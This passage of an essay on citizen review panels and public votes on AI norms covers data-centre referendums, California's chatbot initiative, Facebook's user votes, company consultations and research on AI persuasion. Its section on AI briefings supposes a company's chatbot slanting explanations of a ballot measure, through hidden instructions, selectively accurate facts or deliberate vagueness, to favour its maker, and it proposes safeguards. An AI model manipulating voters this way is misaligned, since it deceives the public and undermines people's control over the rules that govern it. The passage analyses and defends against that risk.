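Another check is to give the same measure to two panels with different organisers. Comparing their tallies would reveal only very heavy steering. For two random panels of 24, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 24), or about 28 percentage points, so a gap of six votes could easily be chance. Comparing their statements would reveal more. If one panel warned voters about 10,000 false alarms and the other did not mention them, critics could check the hearings to find out why.

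## How the public has voted or been consulted on AI and platform rules

A panel's statement is useful only if other people are about to vote. There have been few suitable votes on AI so far. Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centres in 2026, and sponsors in California prepared a statewide initiative on children's chatbots that does not appear to have reached the ballot. No electorate seems to have made a binding choice about how an AI system should behave. The closest precedent is Facebook, whose users voted three times on the company's rules. AI developers have asked the public for advice rather than votes.

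### How much power the public had

The Democracy Levels framework, which Ovadya and colleagues modelled on the automation levels for self-driving cars, grades how far a company or government has handed a decision to a democratic process:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when asked, on a question the authority chose |
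| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority uses a veto or amendment procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that a preset condition triggers automatically |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances |

By these definitions a state initiative is at Level 4 or higher, because enough valid signatures force a vote that the state must obey.

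The levels measure power, not quality. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is at Level 4 when it rules on a single post and at Level 1 when it advises on policy. But Meta did not design the board to represent its users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. A citizens' initiative review can make voters better informed, but it cannot give them more power.

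### Local votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 local contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters had also opposed data centres in six local votes earlier in the year.

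Bonatesta's list contains five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Other measures set zoning rules, required voter approval for large projects or made developers offer financial guarantees. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent of voters said the city council should not approve data centres for AI. Some coverage made the results sound more drastic than they were. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Mother Jones article that said voters everywhere but Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

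Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. A citizens' review panel could hardly have changed a result like this. To defeat the ban, 4,480 people, or 38 percent of those voting, would have had to switch sides, while the largest estimated effect of any Oregon panel's statement on a real election is about 9 percentage points.

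Voters might still have wanted better information. The Monterey Park measure was presented to them as a way to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent possible effects on electricity and water rates. A panel could have asked how much water the proposed centre would use and who would pay for new power lines. The answers matter more than usual because the ban stays in place until voters reverse it at another election.

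Some of the measures were also hard to interpret. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved one by 2,710 to 1,371. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes it as requiring a public vote before the city could create a "tax incremental district" worth or costing $10 million or more. In such a district, the city uses the growth in property tax revenue to pay for development. Someone could read that description without realising that the measure had anything to do with data centres. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a data centre had to vote no on four rezoning questions, whereas in Monterey Park they had to vote yes. Washington's ergonomics initiative showed how easily people mistake which vote supports their view, and one clear sentence in a panel's statement could prevent that.

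Cost would make a full review difficult for small towns. At the estimated price of an Oregon review, a panel would have cost about $19 per voter in Port Washington, compared with about five cents per voter in a statewide vote with 1.5 million participants. Small towns would need something closer to Basel's one-day panel, or would have to share a panel that studied the questions they have in common, such as water use and electricity prices.

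Organisers would also need to be sure that the vote was going ahead. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned for a referendum on a data centre ordinance, and the council repealed the ordinance instead of holding one. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters had no right to a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives.

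These votes were about where AI companies may build, so they reveal little about what people want from a chatbot. A few communities voted on a somewhat closer subject, automated licence plate readers, which are cameras that identify passing cars. Voters rejected them, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026). But those votes decided whether to have the cameras at all, while most decisions about AI norms concern systems that people already use.

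### California's chatbot initiatives

California offered a much better test. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, the state's voters could have been the first in the country to decide initiatives of this kind. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed one in October 2025 that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI then filed its own, which largely restated existing law. Under each proposal, if both passed, the one with more "yes" votes would win. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its filing resembled the drug industry's earlier tactic of backing a weaker rival measure, and voters would have had to work out how two similar-sounding proposals differed.

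The two sponsors merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The official summary, in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), lists what AI companies would have had to do:

- estimate users' ages
- assess the risks to children every year and publish a policy on reducing them
- give parents controls over their children's use
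- take reasonable steps to stop their systems producing harmful or manipulative content for minors
- undergo yearly independent audits and report the findings to the state

Several of these are AI norms or would have forced companies to write some, such as a rule for what counts as "manipulative" when a lonely 15-year-old is talking to a chatbot.

Common Sense Media (2026) called the proposal the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the nation, but a coalition of child safety and civil society groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the coalition's letter, said the protections were too narrow and the measure would limit families' ability to sue. In an LAist interview, a critic objected that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even though the technology was changing quickly.

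A panel can clarify most of this dispute. Its members could compare the proposal with existing law, ask lawyers which lawsuits it would block, and tell voters how hard it would be to amend. Ease of amendment is especially important for AI norms, since a rule that makes sense for this year's chatbots may fit next year's badly.

The lists of supporters and opponents would also have been a poor guide for voters on this measure. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians often feel they lack the information to decide on initiatives, and look for names they trust on each side. The supporters were a children's group and the company that the measure would regulate, while the opponents included other children's advocates.

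Opinion on AI companionship was also less settled than opinion on data centres. When Klaus and colleagues polled Californians in the summer of 2025, 46 percent were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. The Oregon experiments suggest that a statement has most influence when many people are undecided.

Supporters of the measure were cleared to collect signatures in February, but the legislature took up the question instead. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI helped shape the bill in sometimes tense negotiations with its authors. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic secured an exemption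 because it does not allow users under 18.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The alerts raise much the same conflict of values as scanning conversations for planned violence, and some teenagers may also have good reason to fear a parent's reaction. Legislators may well have struck a sensible balance, but the public did not vote on it, while the companies took part in the discussions.

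Anyone planning a review in California should expect that some initiatives will never reach a vote. Of the 2,152 initiatives submitted there since the process began, only 401 reached the ballot, and about a third of those passed. State law also lets sponsors withdraw a measure before the election if they reach a deal with the legislature. Proposals for two state commissions on AI, including the one in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, did not reach the 2026 ballot.

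### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users concluded that the company was claiming permanent rights over whatever they posted. Facebook withdrew the change and promised users a say in future changes. Under its new system, a proposed change to the main documents went to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding only if more than 30 percent of active users took part.

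| Vote | The choice | Votes cast | Result | Approximate turnout | Votes needed to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New principles and statement of rights, or the old terms | 666,000 | 74% for the new documents | 0.3% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | Revised statement of rights and data policy, or the existing ones | 343,000 | 87% for the existing documents | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to user votes, or the existing documents | 669,000 | 88% for the existing documents | 0.07% | 300 million |

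Facebook adopted the new documents every time. In 2009 that was what the voters wanted, and in 2012 it was the opposite.

Facebook gave two main reasons for ending the votes. Elliot Schrage, its head of communications and public policy, said that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Activists had urged people to post ready-made comments to force the June vote. Facebook also argued that it had outgrown the system, since it was now a listed company that answered to regulators around the world. The complaint about comments was fair, but it justified changing the trigger rather than ending the votes.

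The 30 percent rule did more damage, because anyone who didn't vote helped the company's proposal, whatever they thought of it. Turnout in December 2012 would have had to be about 450 times higher to bind Facebook. Nothing in the research on reviews suggests that a statement could raise turnout that much. The flyer in Aargau had no visible effect on turnout, even in an ordinary public election.

The low turnout also left Facebook without a reliable picture of what its users wanted. The 669,000 people who voted in December had chosen to take part in an obscure vote about legal documents, and may have cared far more about privacy than other users did. A random sample of 1,000 users, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, would have measured opinion more reliably.

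A citizens' panel could have helped users understand what they were voting on. The December proposal combined the end of voting with changes to who could send users messages and to how Facebook shared data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. A panel of two dozen users could have written a page explaining each change and noting that voters could not accept one and reject another. Facebook could have delivered that page by e-mail or as a notice in every user's feed, which might have reached voters more easily than Oregon's organisers can.

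The system came close to Level 4 of the Democracy Levels on paper, because enough comments would trigger a vote that could bind the company, but it never rose above Level 1 in practice. When voters cannot reach the quorum, a binding vote becomes a consultation, and people who notice this have little reason to study the question.

In November 2022 Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, polled users on whether to let Donald Trump return to the platform. More than 15 million accounts voted, 52 percent of them in favour, and Musk restored Trump's account. Voting took a single tap, which probably explains much of the difference in turnout from Facebook. But Musk had set no rules in advance about who could vote or whether he would obey the result, and the poll had no way to separate people from automated accounts.

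### What AI developers have asked the public

AI companies have mostly run consultations rather than votes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used a website called Polis to submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They could not reply to one another and heard no witnesses, so they did not deliberate as a review panel does.

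Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike. The organisers then favoured statements with support in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. If 90 percent of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If everyone in one group agrees and half of the other does, the score is

1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50,

although average support across two equal groups would be 75 percent. The method rewards common ground and prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. It also removes the most divisive questions. Statements that put the common good ahead of individual liberty did not make the final list, and neither did statements that put liberty first.

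Anthropic removed duplicate statements, reworded the rest slightly and used them to train a research model. In tests, this model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in a model it released. They place the exercise between Level 0 and Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and Level 3 if it had promised to adopt them.

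OpenAI also began in 2023, giving $100,000 to each of ten teams testing ways to gather public input. One team asked 500 Americans what values ChatGPT should draw on when it answers divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants described their values to a chatbot and judged which of two values would be wiser in a given situation. The team combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser than others. The grants produced methods and prototypes, but OpenAI had not agreed to follow any of the results.

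In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from a range of countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. Researchers compared the rankings with what the document implied and turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI adopted some but not all of these. The participants worked alone, and the company decided which disagreements mattered, so this was Level 1. But it affected the written rules more directly than most such exercises have.

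Meta's community forums are the only large consultations here in which participants deliberated at length. For its 2023 forum on generative AI, the company worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and recruited about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to seem human as long as people knew it was an AI. The organisers reported average opinions and how they had shifted, but participants did not draft a common text. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at Level 1 because they only inform Meta's decisions. Particular changes in Meta's models are hard to trace to the forums.

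Google DeepMind's STELA project was smaller and held discussions with communities that AI developers often overlook. These discussions can reveal problems that a representative sample would miss, but the project was not meant to show what the public as a whole wants.

### Where a review could help

A review needs a question that stays the same from the panel's first day to the vote, a known group of eligible voters, and a binding result.

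| | Fixed question | Known electorate | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding data centre measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advisory referendums, as in Joliet | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's chatbot initiative, if it had reached the ballot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's votes | Yes | Yes | Only above 30% turnout |
| Twitter's poll | Yes | No | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No | Participants only | No |
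| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | No | Participants only | No |
| Meta's community forums | Survey questions only | Participants only | No |

California's initiative is by far the best fit for a citizens' initiative review. It concerned how AI systems should behave, voters could have changed the law, and the arguments on each side depended partly on facts that a panel could check. If a similar measure reaches the ballot, organisers could use Oregon's procedure with few changes. Binding votes on data centres also suit a review, although lopsided opinion and small electorates make the expense harder to justify.

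The result may not have to be legally binding. Korsholm's referendum was only advisory, but most residents voted, evidently expecting it to matter, and the council followed the result. A developer could create the same expectation by publicly promising to follow the result or to publish its reasons if it didn't. People would be more likely to believe this from a company that had already kept such a promise.

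In a consultation, only the participants answer, so there is no wider group of voters to read a panel's statement. Organisers could show a panel's one-page statement to the 1,000 people in a survey, which would probably improve their answers, but giving those people more time and letting them hear from witnesses might do as much good.

Not every AI norm needs a public vote. If a chatbot's tone annoys some users, the company can let them change it. Ovadya and colleagues see the best case for democratic decisions where the effects fall on other people who cannot easily avoid them, and where the stakes justify the cost. A rule on political persuasion meets these conditions better than a rule on how cheerful a chatbot should sound.

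The consultations have also produced some possible ballot questions. Collective Constitutional AI left out the statements on which its groups disagreed, which was reasonable for a list of shared principles. A vote would add the most on those statements, because consensus has failed and a company has to choose a side.

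## Briefings written or delivered by AI

AI companies revise their norms often, and a panel that costs $75,000 or more cannot study every revision. An AI system could read a proposed rule and answer questions about it within minutes. In a review, it could help panelists check claims, draft the statement from their discussion, or explain the finished statement to individual voters. The case for using AI is strongest for checking claims and weakest for conversations with voters, which nobody else sees.

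### Checking claims for the panel

The simplest job for an AI system is to compare each draft sentence with the measure's text. This check would cost almost nothing and would probably have caught the Oregon casino panel's wrong figure for the lottery's share.

Claims that depend on outside evidence are harder to check. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used an AI model that could search the internet to grade thousands of chatbot messages for accuracy. To test this method, they had a similar model rate 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with each fact-checker's, compared with 0.62 between the fact-checkers.

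The model was less accurate on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, it would rate the first higher 97 percent of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 79 percent of the time when they had disagreed. Campaigns mostly fight over claims that experts dispute, so the model would be less reliable on the claims a panel most needs help with.

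AI also cannot look up unpublished information. A panel studying whether a company should scan private conversations would want to know how the company measured its error rates, and might have to question an engineer to find out.

Accuracy does not guarantee balance either. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the AI grader gave 100 out of 100 to a paragraph that recommended Kamala Harris as a "compelling choice" for president, because it found no factual errors. The sentence-by-sentence checks of Oregon's statements could also have passed a one-sided statement if every sentence in it was accurate.

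### Drafting the statement

The best-known attempt to have AI write on behalf of a group is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

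1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. One AI model wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to decide which statements to show the group.
4. Members ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

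This took about 15 minutes per question. To compare the system with human writers, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a mediator. Mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The AI's statements were longer (126 words to 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

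A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, outside judges also rated them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators were members of the public, much like the people who write statements in Oregon. The AI was a version of Chinchilla, which a follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, calls relatively small and dated. Current models should write considerably better. An AI editor could easily have removed the repetition in the Measure 92 statement.

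But the Habermas Machine is designed to write something the group will endorse, while a panel's key findings have to be true. Endorsement doesn't guarantee truth, since the casino panel's mistake had unanimous support. Participants in Tessler and colleagues' study also exchanged opinions without hearing witnesses, which is partly why the exercise was so quick.

Agreement can also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by the scholar Volpe that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A text about a ballot measure that everyone can sign may include little about the points people disagree on, which are the ones voters have to decide. A review avoids this by publishing separate arguments for each side.

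According to the follow-up paper, the Habermas Machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after it processed the members' criticisms. That is a flaw in a summary of group opinion, but Oregon deliberately does something similar by giving even a small minority its own section.

A review would not need the part of the system that predicts people's votes. Prediction is useful with thousands of participants, but 24 panelists can vote on each sentence themselves. Skipping the predictions also avoids a source of unfairness, since the follow-up paper warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English.

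AI drafting would save only a modest amount of money. Oregon's 2010 panels spent the last of their five days writing. Removing that day would have saved at most a fifth of the $125,000 cost, or $25,000, and probably less because recruitment costs the same however long a panel meets.

If AI wrote the panel's text, panelists would also lose a reason to check their claims. Because they had to put their names to an argument, the sentencing panel's minority dropped a savings figure they could not prove. A panelist skimming a fluent AI draft might not notice that a claim had no source. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, the philosopher Bernard Reber (2025) points out that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary of a political debate. AI drafting is therefore safest when panelists first decide which points to make and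 then vote on the AI's wording.

### Explaining a measure in conversation

Voting advice applications already help people choose between parties by asking for their views on policy and matching their answers with the parties' positions. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes how chatbots could take over this role. For a ballot measure, a chatbot could simplify a difficult sentence or answer a question that the panel's page doesn't cover, such as whether citizens could sue food companies under Measure 92.

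It is less clear that people would learn more this way. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as people's own internet searches. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that learning depends more on users' engagement and their confidence in their political abilities than on the chatbot's explanations. If so, chatbots may mostly help people already comfortable with politics, whereas Oregon's statements helped people at every level of political interest. Nobody appears to have tested a chatbot against a panel's statement.

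Researchers know much more about how chatbots change opinions. Lin and colleagues ran one of their experiments on a real ballot measure, a 2024 proposal in Massachusetts to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. They asked 501 people to rate their support from 0 to 100, had each of them talk with a chatbot, and then asked again:

| Support beforehand | What the researchers compared | People | Difference in support afterwards |
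|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | A chatbot arguing for "yes" and a control conversation | 99 | 15 points higher with the "yes" chatbot |
| 20 to 80 | A chatbot arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no" | 193 | 23 points higher with the "yes" chatbot |
| Above 80 | A chatbot arguing for "no" and a control conversation | 209 | 6 points lower with the "no" chatbot |

The 23-point figure is the gap between the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions. If they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 17 to 28 points, so the effect is clearly large. However, the researchers measured support on a scale and did not observe how anyone voted.

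Chatbots had much less effect on support for the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a similar scale, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Most Americans already had firm views of Harris and Trump, while a proposal about psychedelics was newer to them and had no party label. A measure on chatbot behaviour would probably be more like the psychedelics proposal.

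The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. In Canada's 2025 election, the gap in candidate preference between people who talked with chatbots arguing for opposing candidates was 10 points. The gap fell to about 4 points when Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts. In Poland, the same instruction reduced it from about 10 points to 2.

Most of the claims were accurate. In the Massachusetts experiment, the median score from the AI grader was 90 out of 100, with no significant difference between the two sides. But in the presidential experiment, messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than messages for Harris, even though the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. A politically balanced group of 801 laypeople generally agreed with the grader on a sample of 80 statements, so bias in the grader is unlikely to explain the gap.

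In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem in experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models less accurate. The most persuasive chatbots gave the most information, and more of it was wrong, but David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than the truth.

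These experiments may now understate how persuasive AI can be. GPT-4o and Grok-3 were among the strongest models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and developers have long since surpassed them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than human experts do. But Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages.

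A fixed page can also be persuasive. Short AI-written texts changed people's views in three experiments (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). Tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in another study (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). In 2010 an Oregon panel's page shifted readers' views by more than 25 points. But critics could read that page before the election and answer it, which they cannot do with thousands of private conversations.

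### Discussing chatbot rules with a chatbot

An official briefing would explain a measure without arguing for a side. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to this by asking Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout, without telling the models to persuade anyone. The study covered 65 proposals and had 4,088 participants, a quarter of whom talked about travel instead, as a control group.

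After conversations averaging ten minutes, 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Average opinion on each proposal tended to move in a similar direction to that seen in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The control group showed no such pattern.

The deliberative polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the chatbot conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. A voter who talks only with a chatbot never meets someone who would be worse off under the other choice.

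Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from Meta's 2023 community forum and were about chatbots. One was about whether a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to give responses that some people find offensive, and another was about whether chatbots should use data such as people's online activity to personalise their answers. People were therefore discussing AI norms with systems that such norms would govern, and the six models influenced them in much the same way.

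This is some reassurance that no single company's model was strongly biased toward its maker's interests. But the models could all share a bias, because AI companies have similar reasons to prefer loose rules on personal data. The comparison with the deliberative poll might not reveal this either, since Meta commissioned the forum and Llama is Meta's model. Nothing was at stake, and a company facing a binding vote would have much more reason to influence the answers.

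Suppose the vote is on whether a company must stop scanning private conversations for signs of violence, and a voter asks the company's own chatbot to explain the measure. The company could give the chatbot hidden instructions to favour scanning. Even without them, a model trained on the company's explanations of its policies may repeat the company's reasons more readily than its critics'. The chatbot could mention that the software catches 90 percent of real plans for violence but leave out the 10,000 false alarms. Every sentence would be accurate, and the experiments suggest that selected facts are what persuades people.

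A company worried about accusations of bias might instead make its chatbot so cautious that it tells voters almost nothing. This would also help the company if uncertain voters tend to prefer the existing rule.

Even a weak effect could matter. If a third of voters consulted the chatbot and it persuaded three in 100 of them to switch from one side to the other, 1 percent of all voters would switch and the margin would change by two points.

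### Whether voters would trust an AI briefing

Participants in the Habermas Machine study generally knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and many still endorsed them. People who only hear about such a system are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans. Each respondent read about six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and they rated the quality of the process lower on a scale that included trust.

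The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial. This is a particular problem for a vote on AI norms, because attitudes to AI will also affect how people vote. An AI-written briefing could put off many voters who want stricter rules while keeping those content with AI companies.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a similar penalty in the United States and Britain, where people imagined being contacted by either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. By contrast, many of the voters interviewed about Oregon's and Colorado's statements liked that ordinary people had written them, and both camps had moderate trust in Korsholm's jury.

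None of these studies compares trust in the same text when it is attributed to different sources. Researchers could do this cheaply by showing voters one statement and telling some that a citizens' panel wrote it, others that an AI wrote it, and the rest that an AI drafted it and a panel approved it. The last label matters most because it describes the arrangement organisers are most likely to choose.

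Telling voters about a company's conflict of interest would be honest and would help them resist a slanted answer, but it might also lead them to dismiss a correct one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased.

### Possible safeguards

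| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed text that a citizens' panel has approved | Different voters getting different accounts | Oregon and other reviews, without a chatbot |
| Strict instructions to the model | Careless errors and open advocacy | Lin and colleagues' experiments; a toolkit for party primaries |
| Several competing providers | One company's bias | Hewitt and colleagues' experiment |
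| Published conversations | Bias that nobody else can see | Research data, but apparently no official briefing |
| Outside testing | Bias that the company has missed or hidden | Hewitt and colleagues; Hackenburg and colleagues |

Instructions alone are weak protection against false information and bias in an AI's briefings. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* relies on them, which is reasonable for a cheap tool that anyone can use. But Lin and colleagues' chatbots made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be factual. When the company that writes the instructions has a stake in the vote, voters would at least need to see them.

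A fixed text is much easier to check than a chatbot's answers. The statement on Measure 92 had 23 sentences, and researchers could compare each with the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots made 466,769 checkable claims, far too many for people to read. A chatbot that only quotes and simplifies an approved page would keep some of this advantage, but it would often have to tell voters that the page doesn't answer their question.

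Using several AI providers would let voters and journalists compare answers. A model from a company that the measure does not affect would be especially useful. Competition among providers would not remove a bias that the whole industry shares, and people might choose whichever chatbot agreed with them.

Publishing voters' conversations with the chatbot would let critics look for patterns across thousands of answers, but voters' questions can reveal how they plan to vote. Organisers would need consent and have to remove identifying details. They could avoid most of the privacy problem by instead publishing the chatbot's answers to a standard set of questions, although a company could then prepare the model for those questions.

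Outside testers could look for bias before voting starts. They might randomly assign people to discuss the measure with the company's chatbot or an independent one, then compare their support. In Massachusetts, a comparison of two chatbots among 193 people had a standard error of 2.9 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of 3 points, testers would need a standard error of about 3 ÷ 2.8 = 1.07 points. If opinions varied as much as they did in Massachusetts, that would take

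193 × (2.9 ÷ 1.07)² ≈ 1,400 people.

This testing is affordable for a large vote. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining each large departure from deliberative poll results, and they are especially concerned about those that benefit the model's maker. Testers would have to repeat the work whenever the company changed the model or its instructions, so the company should keep both unchanged until voting ends. Even then, testers could miss an effect large enough to decide a vote as close as Measure 92's.

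## A review for public votes on AI norms, step by step

Several authors have proposed giving randomly selected citizens power over AI, and a few have proposed public votes. No published proposal appears to give people a panel's one-page statement just before they vote on an AI norm. The design below, which nobody has tried, would do so. It is based on the evidence from existing reviews and is new except for the ideas credited to others.

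### Earlier proposals

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes a global citizens' assembly to agree on limits for AI and local assemblies to write more specific policies. It cites Irish referendums as a precedent but does not propose public votes on AI.

A later plan, in Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, comes closer and has three stages. First, AI systems would consult people worldwide and draft a constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, "ideally combined with referenda where possible", would report to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and Revel and Pénigaud warn against basing binding decisions on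 such AI-made summaries.

Legal scholarship has also applied the political theorist Jon Elster's "hourglass" model of constitution-making to AI. In it, many people offer ideas, a small group drafts the text in private, and the public or an elected body then votes on it. The drafters would be experts, officials and representatives of interest groups, not voters chosen by lot.

Other proposals leave out the mass vote. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes an option called "Deliberative Review", but its regional panels would contribute to scientific reports and summits instead of advising voters.

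### The example: a user who reveals a planned crime

Suppose voters have to decide whether a chatbot should keep it private when a user discloses a planned crime. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current rule for ChatGPT. Software flags worrying conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

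The threshold for telling the police about a user matters. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user's account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the same person had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that staff had not found credible and imminent planning in the account. The company has since loosened its criteria so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time, and it would now report the same account.

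*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and American law allow, but don't require, companies to give officials personal information in an emergency. The company could therefore let voters decide whether it should do so.

### Who may vote

Users are the easiest group for a company to reach, but a vote of users would leave out the victim of a planned attack who had never opened the chatbot. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) offers a better principle: a system affecting everyone should follow the will of all humanity, and a system affecting only some people should follow the will of those people.

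A world vote would fit that principle for some norms, but no register of the world's voters exists. Such a vote would also set a single rule for every country, which would be a mistake for this norm because reporting a user to a police force that sends a trained negotiator is very different from reporting one to a force that tortures suspects.

The best choice of voters is the electorate of one country, voting at a regular election on norms that would apply to conversations in that country. The voter register already exists, non-users can take part, and in some places the result could become law. If no government will hold such a vote, the second-best option is a vote of users.

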